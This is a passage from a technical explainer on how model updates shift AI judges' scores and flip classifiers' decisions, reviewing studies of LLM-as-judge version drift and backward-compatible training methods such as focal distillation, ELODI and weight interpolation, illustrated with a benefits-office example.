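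After a neutral rewrite that kept only the technical points, Opus 5.5's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the lists for 30 of the papers and found support in the papers' text for 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's.

A paper can have 27 real weaknesses and still deserve a place at a conference. The list doesn't determine how many weaknesses are too many, so it doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is right and Opus 4.6 was too generous. Opus 5.5 also favoured rejecting 7 of 12 papers that had won awards at major conferences and that it did not recognise. This is some evidence that it is too strict, though award committees' judgments are contestable too.

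### Agreement on order despite different acceptance shares

The versions agreed much more about which papers were better than about how many to accept. Guo also asked each model to place every paper on a scale from 0 (the weakest submission) to 100 (the strongest). On 57 papers, the rank correlation between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 was 0.73, although their acceptance shares differed by 44 percentage points. Repeat runs of the same version had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94, so the update changed the order somewhat.

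If a conference accepted the top 30% of papers in each version's ranking, the two Opus versions would agree on about 12 of 17 accepted papers, and the two Gemini versions on 13 of 18. More than a quarter of the places would still go to different papers, even though this method greatly reduced disagreement overall. The method did not bring the decisions measurably closer to the human reviewers' decisions.

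Guo's paper is a single-author preprint, and its most important tests are still to come. ICLR is due to announce its decisions on 16 December 2026, and Guo registered in advance how to compare the models' rankings and ratings with them. The comparison should show whether one version predicts the conference's decisions better than another, but not which version judges papers correctly, because the decisions depend on reviewers who often disagree.

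### Moved origin, changed order and lost resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, treat a model that scores work as a measuring instrument and distinguish three ways in which an update can alter it. They write the score that version v gives to a piece of work x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is a list of assessments of the work on separate criteria, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights w_v set how much each criterion counts, and b_v is a constant the version adds to every total. The function g_v converts the total into a score, and a higher total always gives a higher score.

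If only b_v changes, the origin of the scale moves, so every piece of work gains or loses the same amount before conversion and the order stays the same. The shift can be corrected by calibration, which means scoring a sample with both versions and working out how old scores map to new ones.

If the balance of the weights w_v changes, the order changes. A version that gives more weight to novelty will move some original but flawed work above some careful but unexciting work. The organisation then has to score everything again with the new version or keep using the old one.

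If g_v becomes almost flat, the new version gives nearly everything the same score. No conversion can recover the lost differences, so the organisation shouldn't use that version for this task, at least not with the same prompt.

Zhang and Yang tested three updates of open-weight models on 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Of these, 48 were anchors, a reference set that included 12 proposals with known flaws and 12 without. The table shows results for the other 300. Shifts are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the scores spread. Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair and equals 1 when both put every pair in the same order.

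| Update | Average shift | τ between versions | τ between runs of one version (old, new) | Top-30% turnover | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 | 37% | Moved origin |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (interval includes 0) | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 | 39% | Changed order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 | 59% | Lost resolution |

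Part of the turnover is noise, because two runs of the same version also choose partly different sets. For the old Mistral version, 38% of the top 30% changed between runs. Zhang and Yang estimate that the updates added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. These estimates come from an appendix where total turnover ranges from 34% to 52%, while in their main results the range is 37% to 59%, so the exact figures are uncertain. In all three families, though, the update changed the selection more than a repeat run did.

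The average shift makes Mistral's new version look more generous, which is especially misleading because that version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. The model could still tell the proposals apart in other ways. It wrote a different explanation for each one, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the clean ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores. When the same version reviewed computer code, its scores didn't cluster on one value.

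### Why recalibration cannot undo a reordering

Suppose the old version gives soundness a weight of 0.7 and novelty 0.3, and the new version gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Proposal A scores 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and Proposal B scores 5 and 8.

| | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 |
| Proposal B | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 |

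A recalibration is a function h that estimates the new score from the old one. It is normally increasing, so a higher old score gives a higher estimate. Any increasing h keeps A, with an old score of 6.8, above B, with 5.9, but the new version ranks B above A.

No other kind of function would work for h either, because the old score doesn't record which mix of qualities produced it. A proposal C with 6.8 for both soundness and novelty has the same old score as A, 6.8, but its new score is 6.8 and A's is 5.6. A function can return only one value for an old score of 6.8, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two proposals.

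Zhang and Yang prove a general version of this. If the works being scored vary enough on every criterion, an increasing h that reproduces the new scores exists only when the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a single positive number. Otherwise the two versions rank some pairs of works in opposite orders.

In their results, the new version of Gemma was stricter than the old one by 0.80 SD on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but more lenient by 0.43 SD on the third they had rated highest. Lowering every old score by the average shift of 0.11 SD would therefore move the strong proposals in the wrong direction. For both Gemma and Qwen, even a linear conversion fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved.

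Recalibration can still help when an organisation uses a fixed threshold. In a further test, Zhang and Yang replaced OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, which was stricter by 0.73 SD on the pool. At the acceptance threshold, the two versions disagreed on 33% of the proposals, and recalibration cut this to 19%. But it couldn't change which proposals were in the top 30%, because an increasing conversion keeps the proposals in the same order.

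Zhang and Yang propose that organisations run a check of about 200 model calls on anchors before switching versions. An organisation would look first for collapsed scores, then for more reordering than repeat runs produce, and only then for a shift in the origin. Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs after seeing much of their data, so the good results on the three original updates are weak evidence. But the check also gave sensible results for two later updates, including the change to GPT-5.5.

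### Human grades as a reference

Essay graders disagree less than conference reviewers, so human scores are a more useful reference for essays, though they still can't be treated as correct answers. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models each grade 977 practice essays three times. The essays were for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000, and the human scores came from websites that correct practice essays.

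| Update | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. The update from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, yet the correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, so a school that monitored only this correlation would have missed the fall. Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change severity but barely affect a stricter measure of agreement with humans that takes the size of differences into account. The prediction was wrong, because that measure also changed in four of the five updates.

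Scoring 100 essays with known human scores under each version was enough to remove the average shift between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but disagreements about individual essays remained. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays when the human score was a pass. Recalibration cut this to 10%, but another 16% now passed when the human score was a fail, so over a quarter of the decisions still differed from the human reference.

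Sunkavalli wrote the analysis plan before collecting data, but the evidence for the date is a record that Sunkavalli controls. The models also ran on Amazon's servers, so some of the shifts could come from changes in the serving software. Sunkavalli had the models grade the same 12 essays at three points during the study to check whether any model had changed while keeping the same name. These checks found no such change in scoring, but they revealed that the provider had cut off access to Sonnet 4 partway through.

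The study by Yu and colleagues of models that grade search results goes further and treats human grades as correct, so its "regressions" count as negative flips. With the direct prompt, the regression rate was 28.0% when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini. GPT-4o Mini had graded about 58% of the passages correctly. If GPT-5 Mini had misgraded only 28% of those, agreement with the human grades would have fallen by at most 16 points, but it fell by 20 to 22. The 28.0% must therefore be a share of all passages, as the 5.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite presumably is too. This means GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

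Smaller updates preserved much more, with a rate of only 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Yu and colleagues also warn against going back to an older, cheaper model. With the same prompt, 6.7% of grades went from right to wrong when moving from Llama 3 to 3.1, compared with 21.8% when moving back. But the 21.8% is just the positive flip rate of the original update, since reversing an update undoes every correction it made.

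All these figures depend on treating the human graders as right. If two careful people could reasonably disagree about whether a passage deserves a 1 or a 2, a change between those grades is a verdict shift and can't be called a regression, because there is no agreed correct grade.

### Whether newer versions are harsher

Guo's results suggest that newer models are harsher reviewers. The acceptance share fell in seven of eleven steps between consecutive generations, by at least 25 points in six of them. It rose in two steps, by 8 and 12 points, and stayed the same in the other two. This count overstates the evidence a little because three of the large falls compare different Gemini 4 models with the same Gemini 3.8 Flash.

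Zhang and Yang tested and rejected the assumption that newer judges are stricter. Qwen and Mistral became more lenient, and DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its less capable "flash" model. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the direction for Gemma was unclear. In Sunkavalli's study, three updates made grading harsher and two made it more lenient. Sonnet changed direction from one update to the next.

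The studies tested different models, so their results don't conflict about any particular update. The type of work being judged can't fully explain why the results differ, since Guo's study and Zhang and Yang's both used machine-learning research. But it does matter, because Qwen's shift towards leniency almost disappeared when the models reviewed computer code. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 was 68 points on Guo's original sample but only 14 on 21 papers from the previous year's conference.

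A version that finds more faults doesn't always give lower scores. Opus 5.5 listed more weaknesses than Opus 4.6 and gave lower ratings, but Qwen 3.6 listed an average of 0.77 more defects per proposal than its predecessor and gave higher scores.

An organisation therefore has to measure the shift on its own cases. In Sunkavalli's tests, grading the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, the 19-point fall between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, took about 100 essays.

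## Training a new model to keep the old one's correct decisions

An organisation that finds too many reversals can reject the new version. A developer can also act earlier by training the new model to keep the old one's correct behaviour. This is the aim of backward-compatible training, a term that first referred only to keeping stored data usable after an update.

### Comparable embeddings and preserved decisions

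An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from an input, so that similar inputs get similar lists. To find other photos of the same face, search software compares one photo's embedding with the stored embeddings of the rest of the collection. A new model version usually produces embeddings that don't match the stored ones, so the software has to process every photo again before the search works. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, note that reprocessing is a minor inconvenience for a personal collection, but the time and computation may be prohibitive for a very large one.

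Researchers have trained new models whose embeddings can be compared directly with the old model's. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) describes the method as keeping the old model's classifier, the part that turns an embedding into a category, fixed as a reference while the new model learns. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (2022) extends the idea from one update to a series. The compatibility constraint often makes the new model less accurate than one trained without it. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) attributes this to the new embeddings having to match imperfect old ones.

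Comparable embeddings don't prevent negative flips. When Yan and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, the NFR was 6.44% with ordinary training and 6.39% with Shen's method. In *ELODI*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022) replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 and measured 4.30% with ordinary training and 4.34% with Shen's method. This is probably because the method aligns embeddings with whole categories, so a photo's embedding can stay near its own category and still end up slightly nearer to another. If the benefits office stored embeddings to spot duplicate applications, the method would spare it from reprocessing its archive but wouldn't protect eligible people from new refusals.

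### Focal distillation

Ordinary training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for each example, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. It does not depend on the old model's decision.

The simplest change is to give more weight to the examples that the old model classified correctly. Yan and colleagues doubled the penalty on these, which lowered the NFR only from 6.44% to 5.72%. On a collection of wildlife photographs, it raised the NFR from 7.77% to 11.07%. They found it hard to choose a weight large enough to have an effect that didn't also make the network memorise those examples. Reweighting worked better when ResNet-50 replaced ResNet-18, and both the NFR and the error rate fell by more than a percentage point.

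Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, gives the new model more to learn from. A classifier first gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and chooses the answer with the highest one. The distance between the two versions on one example can then be

D = ½ × Σ (new logit − old logit)²

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Ordinary distillation adds D to the penalty for every example. This pulls the new model towards the old one's mistakes just as strongly as towards its correct decisions, so it prevents positive flips as well as negative ones.

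Focal distillation, which Yan and colleagues introduced, pulls harder where the old model was right. The penalty for each example becomes

−log p + (α + β × c) × D

where c is 1 if the old model classified the example correctly and 0 if it didn't. The weight α applies to every example, and β is the extra weight for the old model's correct decisions.

Suppose version 1 of the office's model gave an eligible applicant's file a logit of 2.0 for approval and 0.5 for refusal. Partway through training, version 2 gives the same file 0.8 and 1.1, so it would refuse. D is ½ × (1.2² + 0.6²), or 0.9. With α = 1 and β = 5, focal distillation adds 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 to the penalty, which pushes version 2 towards approval. If the applicant had been ineligible, version 1's approval would have been a mistake, and focal distillation would have added only 0.9.

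Yan and colleagues tried several weights on the two ResNet-18 models. The old model's error rate was 30.24%.

| Training | α | β | New error | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0 | 0 | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Imitating only the old model's correct decisions | 0 | 1 | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Ordinary distillation | 1 | 0 | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 1 | 1 | 30.59% | 2.75% |
| Focal distillation | 1 | 5 | 30.47% | 2.35% |
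| Focal distillation | 1 | 20 | 33.55% | 6.94% |

Training the new model to imitate only the old model's correct decisions worked worse than ordinary distillation. Yan and colleagues explain that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples before it can reproduce the correct decisions on new photos. Focal distillation therefore still copies the old model's mistakes, but when β is 5 it gives them a sixth of the weight it gives correct decisions.

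Training a new model to keep the old one's correct decisions also prevents some corrections. Calculated from the error rates and the NFR, the positive flip rate fell from 6.4% to 2.1% in the best case. This did little harm overall, because ordinary retraining of the same network brought no overall improvement. When ResNet-50 replaced ResNet-18, focal distillation cut the NFR from 4.9% to 2.9% and the positive flip rate from 9.3% to 6.8%. Out of every 1,000 photos, it prevented about 20 new mistakes and about 25 corrections. In a benefits office, some people would keep a correct decision while others would miss out on one that an ordinary update would have given them. The office could defend this only if losing a correct decision were worse than never getting one.

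Focal distillation sacrifices much more accuracy when the old model is poor. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests on wildlife photographs, the old model was trained on half of the training images and got 79% of the test photos wrong. An ordinary update reduced the error rate to 36%, with an NFR of 3.8%. Focal distillation nearly halved the NFR, to 2.0%, but reduced the error rate only to 67%.

### Distilling an ensemble into one model

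Ensembles reduce flips without tying the new model to the old one. Yan and colleagues made each version an average of 16 ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. The NFR between the two ensembles was 1.70%, and both had an error rate of about 26%, lower than a single network's 30%. But each ensemble had 187 million parameters, compared with 12 million for one network, and had to run all 16 networks for every decision.

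Zhao and colleagues explain why averaging works. If a developer trains the same network many times, the logits for one photo vary around an average. If one logit has a variance of v, the average of m networks has a variance of v/m, and the difference between two independent ensembles has a variance of 2v/m. With eight networks in each ensemble, the typical difference is √8, or about 2.8, times smaller than between two single networks. Two very large ensembles of the same design would hardly differ. If the designs differ, their averages also differ, so some flips remain however many networks each ensemble has.

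The researchers trained 256 copies of ResNet-18 and found that the differences between their logits fitted this account well. They also found that ensembles remove many flips on photos far from the decision boundary, where two single networks happen to give very different logits. An office that double-checked only applications near its threshold would miss such flips.

Ensemble Logit Difference Inhibition (ELODI) is meant to provide the same stability with only one network running after deployment. The developer trains eight copies of the new network and averages their logits. A ninth network then learns to match this average on the ten highest-scoring categories, while also learning from the correct labels. The developer deploys the ninth network and discards the other eight.

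The table compares methods for replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50. The last column follows from the other three.

| Method | Old error | New error | NFR | Positive flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.24% | 24.66% | 4.30% | 9.88% |
| Ordinary distillation | 30.24% | 28.38% | 3.20% | 5.06% |
| Focal distillation | 30.24% | 26.32% | 2.90% | 6.82% |
| ELODI | 30.95% | 23.10% | 2.11% | 9.96% |
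| Ensembles of eight | 26.34% | 22.44% | 1.95% | 5.85% |

The comparison is a little unfair to focal distillation, because its figures match those of Yan and colleagues, whose ordinary ResNet-50 was weaker than the one in the first row. Still, ELODI halved the NFR and kept the corrections. It can do both because it reduces the effect of chance on each version's training, which makes two versions disagree less often, rather than making the new model imitate the old one.

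ELODI achieves its NFR of 2.11% only when the old version was also trained with ELODI. Most organisations adopting it would start with an old version trained in the ordinary way. For them, Zhao and colleagues add a second distillation term that pulls the new network towards the old one, which gave an NFR of about 2.5%. ELODI suits a long series of updates because each version can be trained without reference to any particular predecessor. Across three successive networks, the NFR between any two was at most 2.25%, compared with 3.9% to 4.4% for ordinary training.

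ELODI also worked on text, cutting the NFR from 0.93% to 0.29% between two versions of a program that sorts news articles into four subjects. ELODI requires training nine networks instead of one, and running the other eight while training the ninth. That would be a serious expense for a large language model.

### Adding new categories

Some updates give a model more possible answers. The benefits office might add "refer to a caseworker" to approval and refusal. Because the new version can choose this answer instead of the old ones, it will unnecessarily refer some files that version 1 decided correctly.

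In November 2025, Ricci and colleagues proposed margin-preserving training in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. During training, the program adds a constant k to the logits of the new categories, and removes it afterward. Suppose that k is 1.5, "cat" is an old category, "dog" is a new one, and a photo of a cat gets a logit of 3 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". Adding k raises "dog" to 3.5, above "cat", so the program adjusts the parameters until "cat" leads by more than 1.5 without k. When the model is in use, that wider margin makes it harder for a small shift to change the decision from "cat" to "dog".

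The head start has the opposite effect on the new categories, which the model can get right in training without learning them well. Ricci and colleagues compensate with focal distillation from two models at once. One is the old model, and the other is a new model with ordinary training on all the categories. Their full objective is

L_k + λ × FD(old model) + λ × FD(ordinary new model)

where L_k is the cross-entropy loss with the head start included, FD is the focal distillation term and λ sets how much imitation counts.

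The main test compared an old model trained on 500 ImageNet categories with a new one trained on 1,000. It measured negative flips on photos from the original 500.

| Method | Error, old categories | Error, all categories | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.40% | 32.88% | 9.15% |
| Focal distillation | 27.73% | 32.69% | 8.09% |
| ELODI | 27.28% | 32.13% | 7.61% |
| Head start only | 26.23% | 34.13% | 7.71% |
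| Margin-preserving training | 24.68% | 32.76% | 6.09% |

The full method cut the NFR by a third and hardly changed the overall error rate. But errors fell on the old categories and rose on the new ones, which make up half of the test photos. Calculated from the table, the error rate on new categories was 37.4% with ordinary training and 40.8% with margin-preserving training. For the office, this would mean fewer reversed approvals and refusals but more missed referrals.

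Ricci and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a more modern type of network, by retraining only its final layer on a smaller set of photos. The NFR fell from 7.08% to 3.26%. A developer has to train the second reference model and find a suitable k by trial and error. Ricci and colleagues used 4 for one collection and 1.5 for the other.

### A compatibility adapter for language models

Developers often adapt a language model to a task by training only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. When they replace the underlying model, they have to train a new adapter too. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) found that the update produces negative flips even if the developer trains both adapters the same way.

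Their remedy is a compatibility adapter for the new model. It begins as a copy of the new model's ordinary task adapter and then gets further training on the same examples. At each token (a fragment of text), the program checks whether the compatibility adapter predicts the correct next token. If it does, the program moves the adapter's probabilities towards those of the new model with its ordinary adapter. If it doesn't, the program moves them towards those of the old version, which may do better there. The developer needs both versions during training but deploys only the new model with its compatibility adapter.

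Unlike focal distillation, this rule does not depend on whether the old version was right. Echterhoff and colleagues tested their rule on an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, using questions about everyday physical tasks. It reduced the NFR by 34%, compared with 26% for imitating the old version at every token and 20% for imitating it only where it was right.

The table shows some of their results. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. PIQA contains the everyday physical questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

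| Update | Test | New accuracy, ordinary → compatible | NFR, ordinary → compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag | 72.9% → 79.5% | 10.27% → 6.10% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | PIQA | 74.8% → 79.3% | 11.59% → 7.62% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | HellaSwag | 78.0% → 77.9% | 3.09% → 3.33% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | GSM8K | 48.2% → 50.7% | 5.88% → 4.17% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 30.0% → 27.0% | 2.01% → 1.97% |

The largest reduction in NFR, 41%, came from the first update in the table, but much of it reflects higher accuracy. The relative NFR, which adjusts for accuracy, fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 41%. The adapter helped least when the old version was much weaker than the new one. Phi 1 solved only 3% of the mathematics problems, and making its successor behave more like it lowered accuracy by 3 points and barely changed the NFR.

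Summaries of conversations have no single correct answer, so the researchers counted a negative flip whenever the new model's summary shared fewer words with a human-written one than the old model's did. The adapter reduced these flips by 16% to 27%. Because a difference of one word can count as a flip, the rates are high (49% for the ordinary Llama update) and are a poor measure of serious failures.

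Echterhoff and colleagues also want a new version to stay consistent when both versions are wrong, because users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake. This makes sense for someone who uses a writing assistant every day, but it doesn't help a benefits applicant who gets a single decision and is wrongly refused.

The method doesn't cover updates that change how the model divides text into tokens, as the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3 did. It also requires access to both models' internal outputs, so it is of little use to customers whose API returns only text. The language models in the experiments all date from 2023, and most of the image experiments used ResNet, which is about a decade old. The results show that the methods can work, but a developer can't use the percentages to predict the results for a 2026 model.

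### Which groups bear the flips

A low NFR can hide a large loss for one group of people. Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*, studied updates in which a developer gathers more training data, but mostly about one group. They compared three ways of training the new model:

- Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples.
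- Worst-group training gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss.
- Group-referenced training gives more weight to whichever group has gained least, or lost most, compared with the old model.

Suppose the office's old model had an average loss of 0.20 for salaried applicants and 0.50 for the self-employed. Partway through training, the new model's losses are 0.25 and 0.40. Worst-group training would focus on the self-employed, because 0.40 is the higher loss. Group-referenced training would focus on salaried applicants, because their loss has risen by 0.05 while the other group's has fallen.

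In one experiment, the model had to predict whether the person in a celebrity photo had blond hair. The four groups were the combinations of hair colour (blond or not) and gender as labelled in the data. The old model was trained on 40% of the training photos, and the new one on those plus all the remaining photos from one group. The table gives averages over four runs, each with a different group receiving the extra photos.

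| Old model's training | New model's training | Largest fall in a group's accuracy | Largest rise | Highest NFR in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 4.7 points | 7.9 points | 6.8% |
| Ordinary | Worst-group | 7.9 points | 53.1 points | 7.9% |
| Ordinary | Group-referenced | 1.5 points | 24.2 points | 4.7% |
| Worst-group | Ordinary | 48.3 points | 5.5 points | 48.4% |
| Worst-group | Worst-group | 3.4 points | 1.6 points | 4.7% |
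| Worst-group | Group-referenced | 1.7 points | 1.3 points | 4.2% |

In the fourth row, the ordinary update changed nearly half of all decisions in one group from right to wrong, even though the old model had been between 90% and 94% accurate for every group. Both alternatives prevented this.

The first three rows show a conflict between protecting existing accuracy and reducing inequality, because a rule that no group may lose accuracy favours the groups that the old model already served well. In those rows, the old model was 99% accurate for its best group and 37% for its worst. With worst-group training, one group, presumably the one that started at 37%, gained 53 points and another lost 8. Group-referenced training limited the largest loss to 1.5 points, but its largest gain was less than half as big.

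Bertran and colleagues also tried to protect individuals by giving more weight to each training example on which the new model did worse than the old one. The results were mostly close to those of ordinary training, because doing well on particular training photos didn't carry over to new ones. The group methods need to know which group each training example belongs to. The experiments simulated an extreme imbalance in new data, so a typical update would probably do less damage than the fourth row suggests.

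Comparing the NFR between groups can mislead. Bertran and colleagues prove that a group's NFR can never exceed the old model's accuracy or the new model's error rate for that group. If the old model was right for only 37% of a group, the group's NFR cannot be higher than 37%, even if the new model gets everyone in it wrong. The conditional NFR would then be 100%, so it is the better measure for comparing groups.

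### When the old labels were wrong

In focal distillation, "correct" means that the old model's answer matches the label in the training data. Suppose the benefits office's labels come from past decisions by its staff, who misread a rule for years and refused eligible self-employed people. Version 1 learned to refuse such applicants too, and because its refusals match the labels, focal distillation gives them the extra weight β. Version 2 then gets the largest penalty for departing from these refusals, even though it ought to change them.

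Testing would not reveal the problem if the test cases had the same faulty labels. An approval by version 2 would count as a negative flip even though it corrected an unjust denial, so a developer who chose the version with the lowest NFR would favor versions that repeat the old mistake.

Errors in the labels or the old model can affect the other methods too. ELODI averages out differences between training runs, but all eight networks learn from the same labels, so averaging doesn't remove errors they share. Group-referenced training would measure the self-employed group's losses against the wrong answers. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that their adapter could pass on an old model's biases, but they didn't investigate this risk.

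The office would have to correct the labels before using them to train version 2 or count its flips. Requests to its hardship fund may have no correct label, because the rules often allow either answer. Distillation can still keep version 2 close to version 1 on these requests if β is zero, because the distance D doesn't depend on a label. That would reduce verdict shifts in both directions, so it would also keep refusals that a new version might reasonably have turned into approvals.

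## Using the old model alongside the new one

Distillation needs the old model only during training. An organisation can also keep using the old model after the update, by mixing its parameters into the new model or by running both.

### Mixing old and new parameters

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, studied updates in which a developer has gathered more training examples for a text classifier. The usual approach is to go back to a general pretrained language model and fine-tune it on all the examples. Schumann and colleagues instead continue training from the old classifier, and then average the old and new parameters:

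mixed parameter = α × old parameter + (1 − α) × new parameter

If a parameter is 0.20 in the old model and 0.60 in the new one, and α is 0.45, the mixed parameter is 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.42. The same α applies to every parameter. Setting α to 1 gives the old model, and setting it to 0 gives the new one.

The developer chooses α after training, by taking the largest value that keeps most of the accuracy gain on validation examples. The developer can change α later without retraining, so if users complain about reversed decisions, the developer can quickly move the model closer to the old one.

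In one test, the classifier sorted requests to a virtual assistant into 60 kinds. The update increased the number of training examples from 1,000 to 1,500. The old model was 81.8% accurate. The last column of the table can be calculated from the accuracies and the NFR.

| New model | Accuracy | NFR | Positive flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from the general model | 83.4% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
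| Trained further from the old model | 83.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Mixed with the old model, α = 0.45 | 83.4% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Average of 16 new models, mixed with the old one | 83.5% | 0.7% | 2.4% |

The mixed model made 14 fewer new mistakes per 1,000 requests than the model in the second row, but also 12 fewer corrections. On questions to a bank, mixing halved the NFR from 1.6% to 0.8% but lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 85.5%.

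The mixed model is a single model, so running it takes no more compute than running either model alone. Averaging the two models' outputs gave similar results but doubled the compute needed for each decision. The version in the last row also produces a single model, but it takes 16 training runs.

Mixing works only if each parameter has roughly the same function in both models, which isn't guaranteed when the two were trained separately. When Schumann and colleagues mixed the old model with the one retrained from the general model, accuracy was low for most values of α. The retrained model's parameters were three times as far from the old model's as were those of the model made by training the old one further. Mixing is impossible if the new architecture has a different number of parameters, as when Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5.

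Mixing the models also works poorly when categories are added, because the old model never learned to choose them. When a news classifier gained a fourth topic, the mixed model had an NFR of 3.6%, no better than the 3.5% from ordinary retraining. If the benefits office added "refer to a caseworker" as a third outcome, mixing in too much of version 1 would stop the model from referring anyone.

### Combining the two models' outputs

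Gated fusion runs both models and decides for each input how much to rely on each. Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, add a small learned component, the gate, that outputs a number g between 0 and 1. In simplified form, the combined score is

g × new score + (1 − g) × old score

Suppose a positive score means approval. Version 1 gives an eligible applicant's file 1.5 and version 2 gives it −0.5. If g is 0.5, the combined score is 0.5 and the office approves the application. If g is 0.8, the score is −0.1 and the office refuses it. The gate therefore has to learn which kinds of file version 1 handles better. Unlike mixing parameters, combining scores works when the two models have different architectures.

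Gated fusion reduced negative flips by 62% on average. In a closer analysis, Lai and colleagues found that it repaired 69.9% of the flips and introduced 7.9% new ones. When they removed the old model, the flips came back. Stored outputs can partly replace the old model, but only for inputs it has already processed, and a new benefits applicant rarely submits the same details as an earlier one.

Reranking divides the work differently. The new model proposes several answers, and the old model chooses among them. Cai and colleagues call this backward-congruent reranking and write it as

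chosen answer = the y in GEN_new(x) with the highest p_old(y | x)

where GEN_new(x) is the set of answers that the new model proposes for input x, and p_old(y | x) is the probability that the old model gives to answer y. If the benefits office used a model to turn applicants' letters into records of income, residence and household size, version 2 could draft ten records from each letter and version 1 could pick one.

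Reranking with the old model only helps if the candidates differ, but the most probable answers from one model tend to be nearly identical. Cai and colleagues got more variety by randomly switching off parts of the new network each time it produced a candidate. They tested reranking on the voice-assistant program described earlier, in which a larger language model replaced a smaller one. The old program interpreted 85.67% of requests entirely correctly. The last column is again calculated from the others.

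| Method | Accuracy | NFR | Positive flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 87.04% | 3.16% | 4.53% |
| Distillation from the old model | 87.69% | 1.97% | 3.99% |
| Ensemble of five new models | 87.65% | 2.70% | 4.68% |
| Reranking by the old model | 87.49% | 0.69% | 2.51% |

Reranking prevented by far the most new mistakes, but it also prevented many corrections. Cai and colleagues compared the old model's choices with those of an ideal chooser that knew the right answers. The ideal chooser's NFR was 0.65%, hardly lower than the old model's 0.69%, but its accuracy was higher, at 92.68%. The old model had often passed over a correct answer that the new model proposed.

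The method suits answers with many parts, such as a record or a parsed sentence, but it doesn't help when only two answers exist, such as "approve" and "refuse". If version 2 proposed both, version 1 would pick whichever it assigned the higher probability, which is the decision version 1 would have made on its own.

### Deciding which stored predictions to overwrite

Some organisations store a model's predictions for a whole collection, such as labels for a photo archive. In *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, Träuble and colleagues (2021) ask what to do with these predictions when a better model becomes available. Running the new model on everything may cost too much, so the organisation has to choose which cases to re-evaluate. It then has to decide whether to overwrite each stored prediction that differs from the new one.

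A probabilistic rule uses both predictions to estimate how likely each possible answer is to be correct. Suppose that half the people in the benefits office's archive are eligible, and that version 1 refused one person in the archive whom version 2 would approve. Assume that version 1 is right 85% of the time and version 2 90% of the time, for eligible and ineligible people alike, and that their errors are unrelated. An eligible person gets this pair of decisions with probability 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.135, and an ineligible person with probability 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085. The chance that approval is correct is therefore 0.135 ÷ (0.135 + 0.085), or about 61%.

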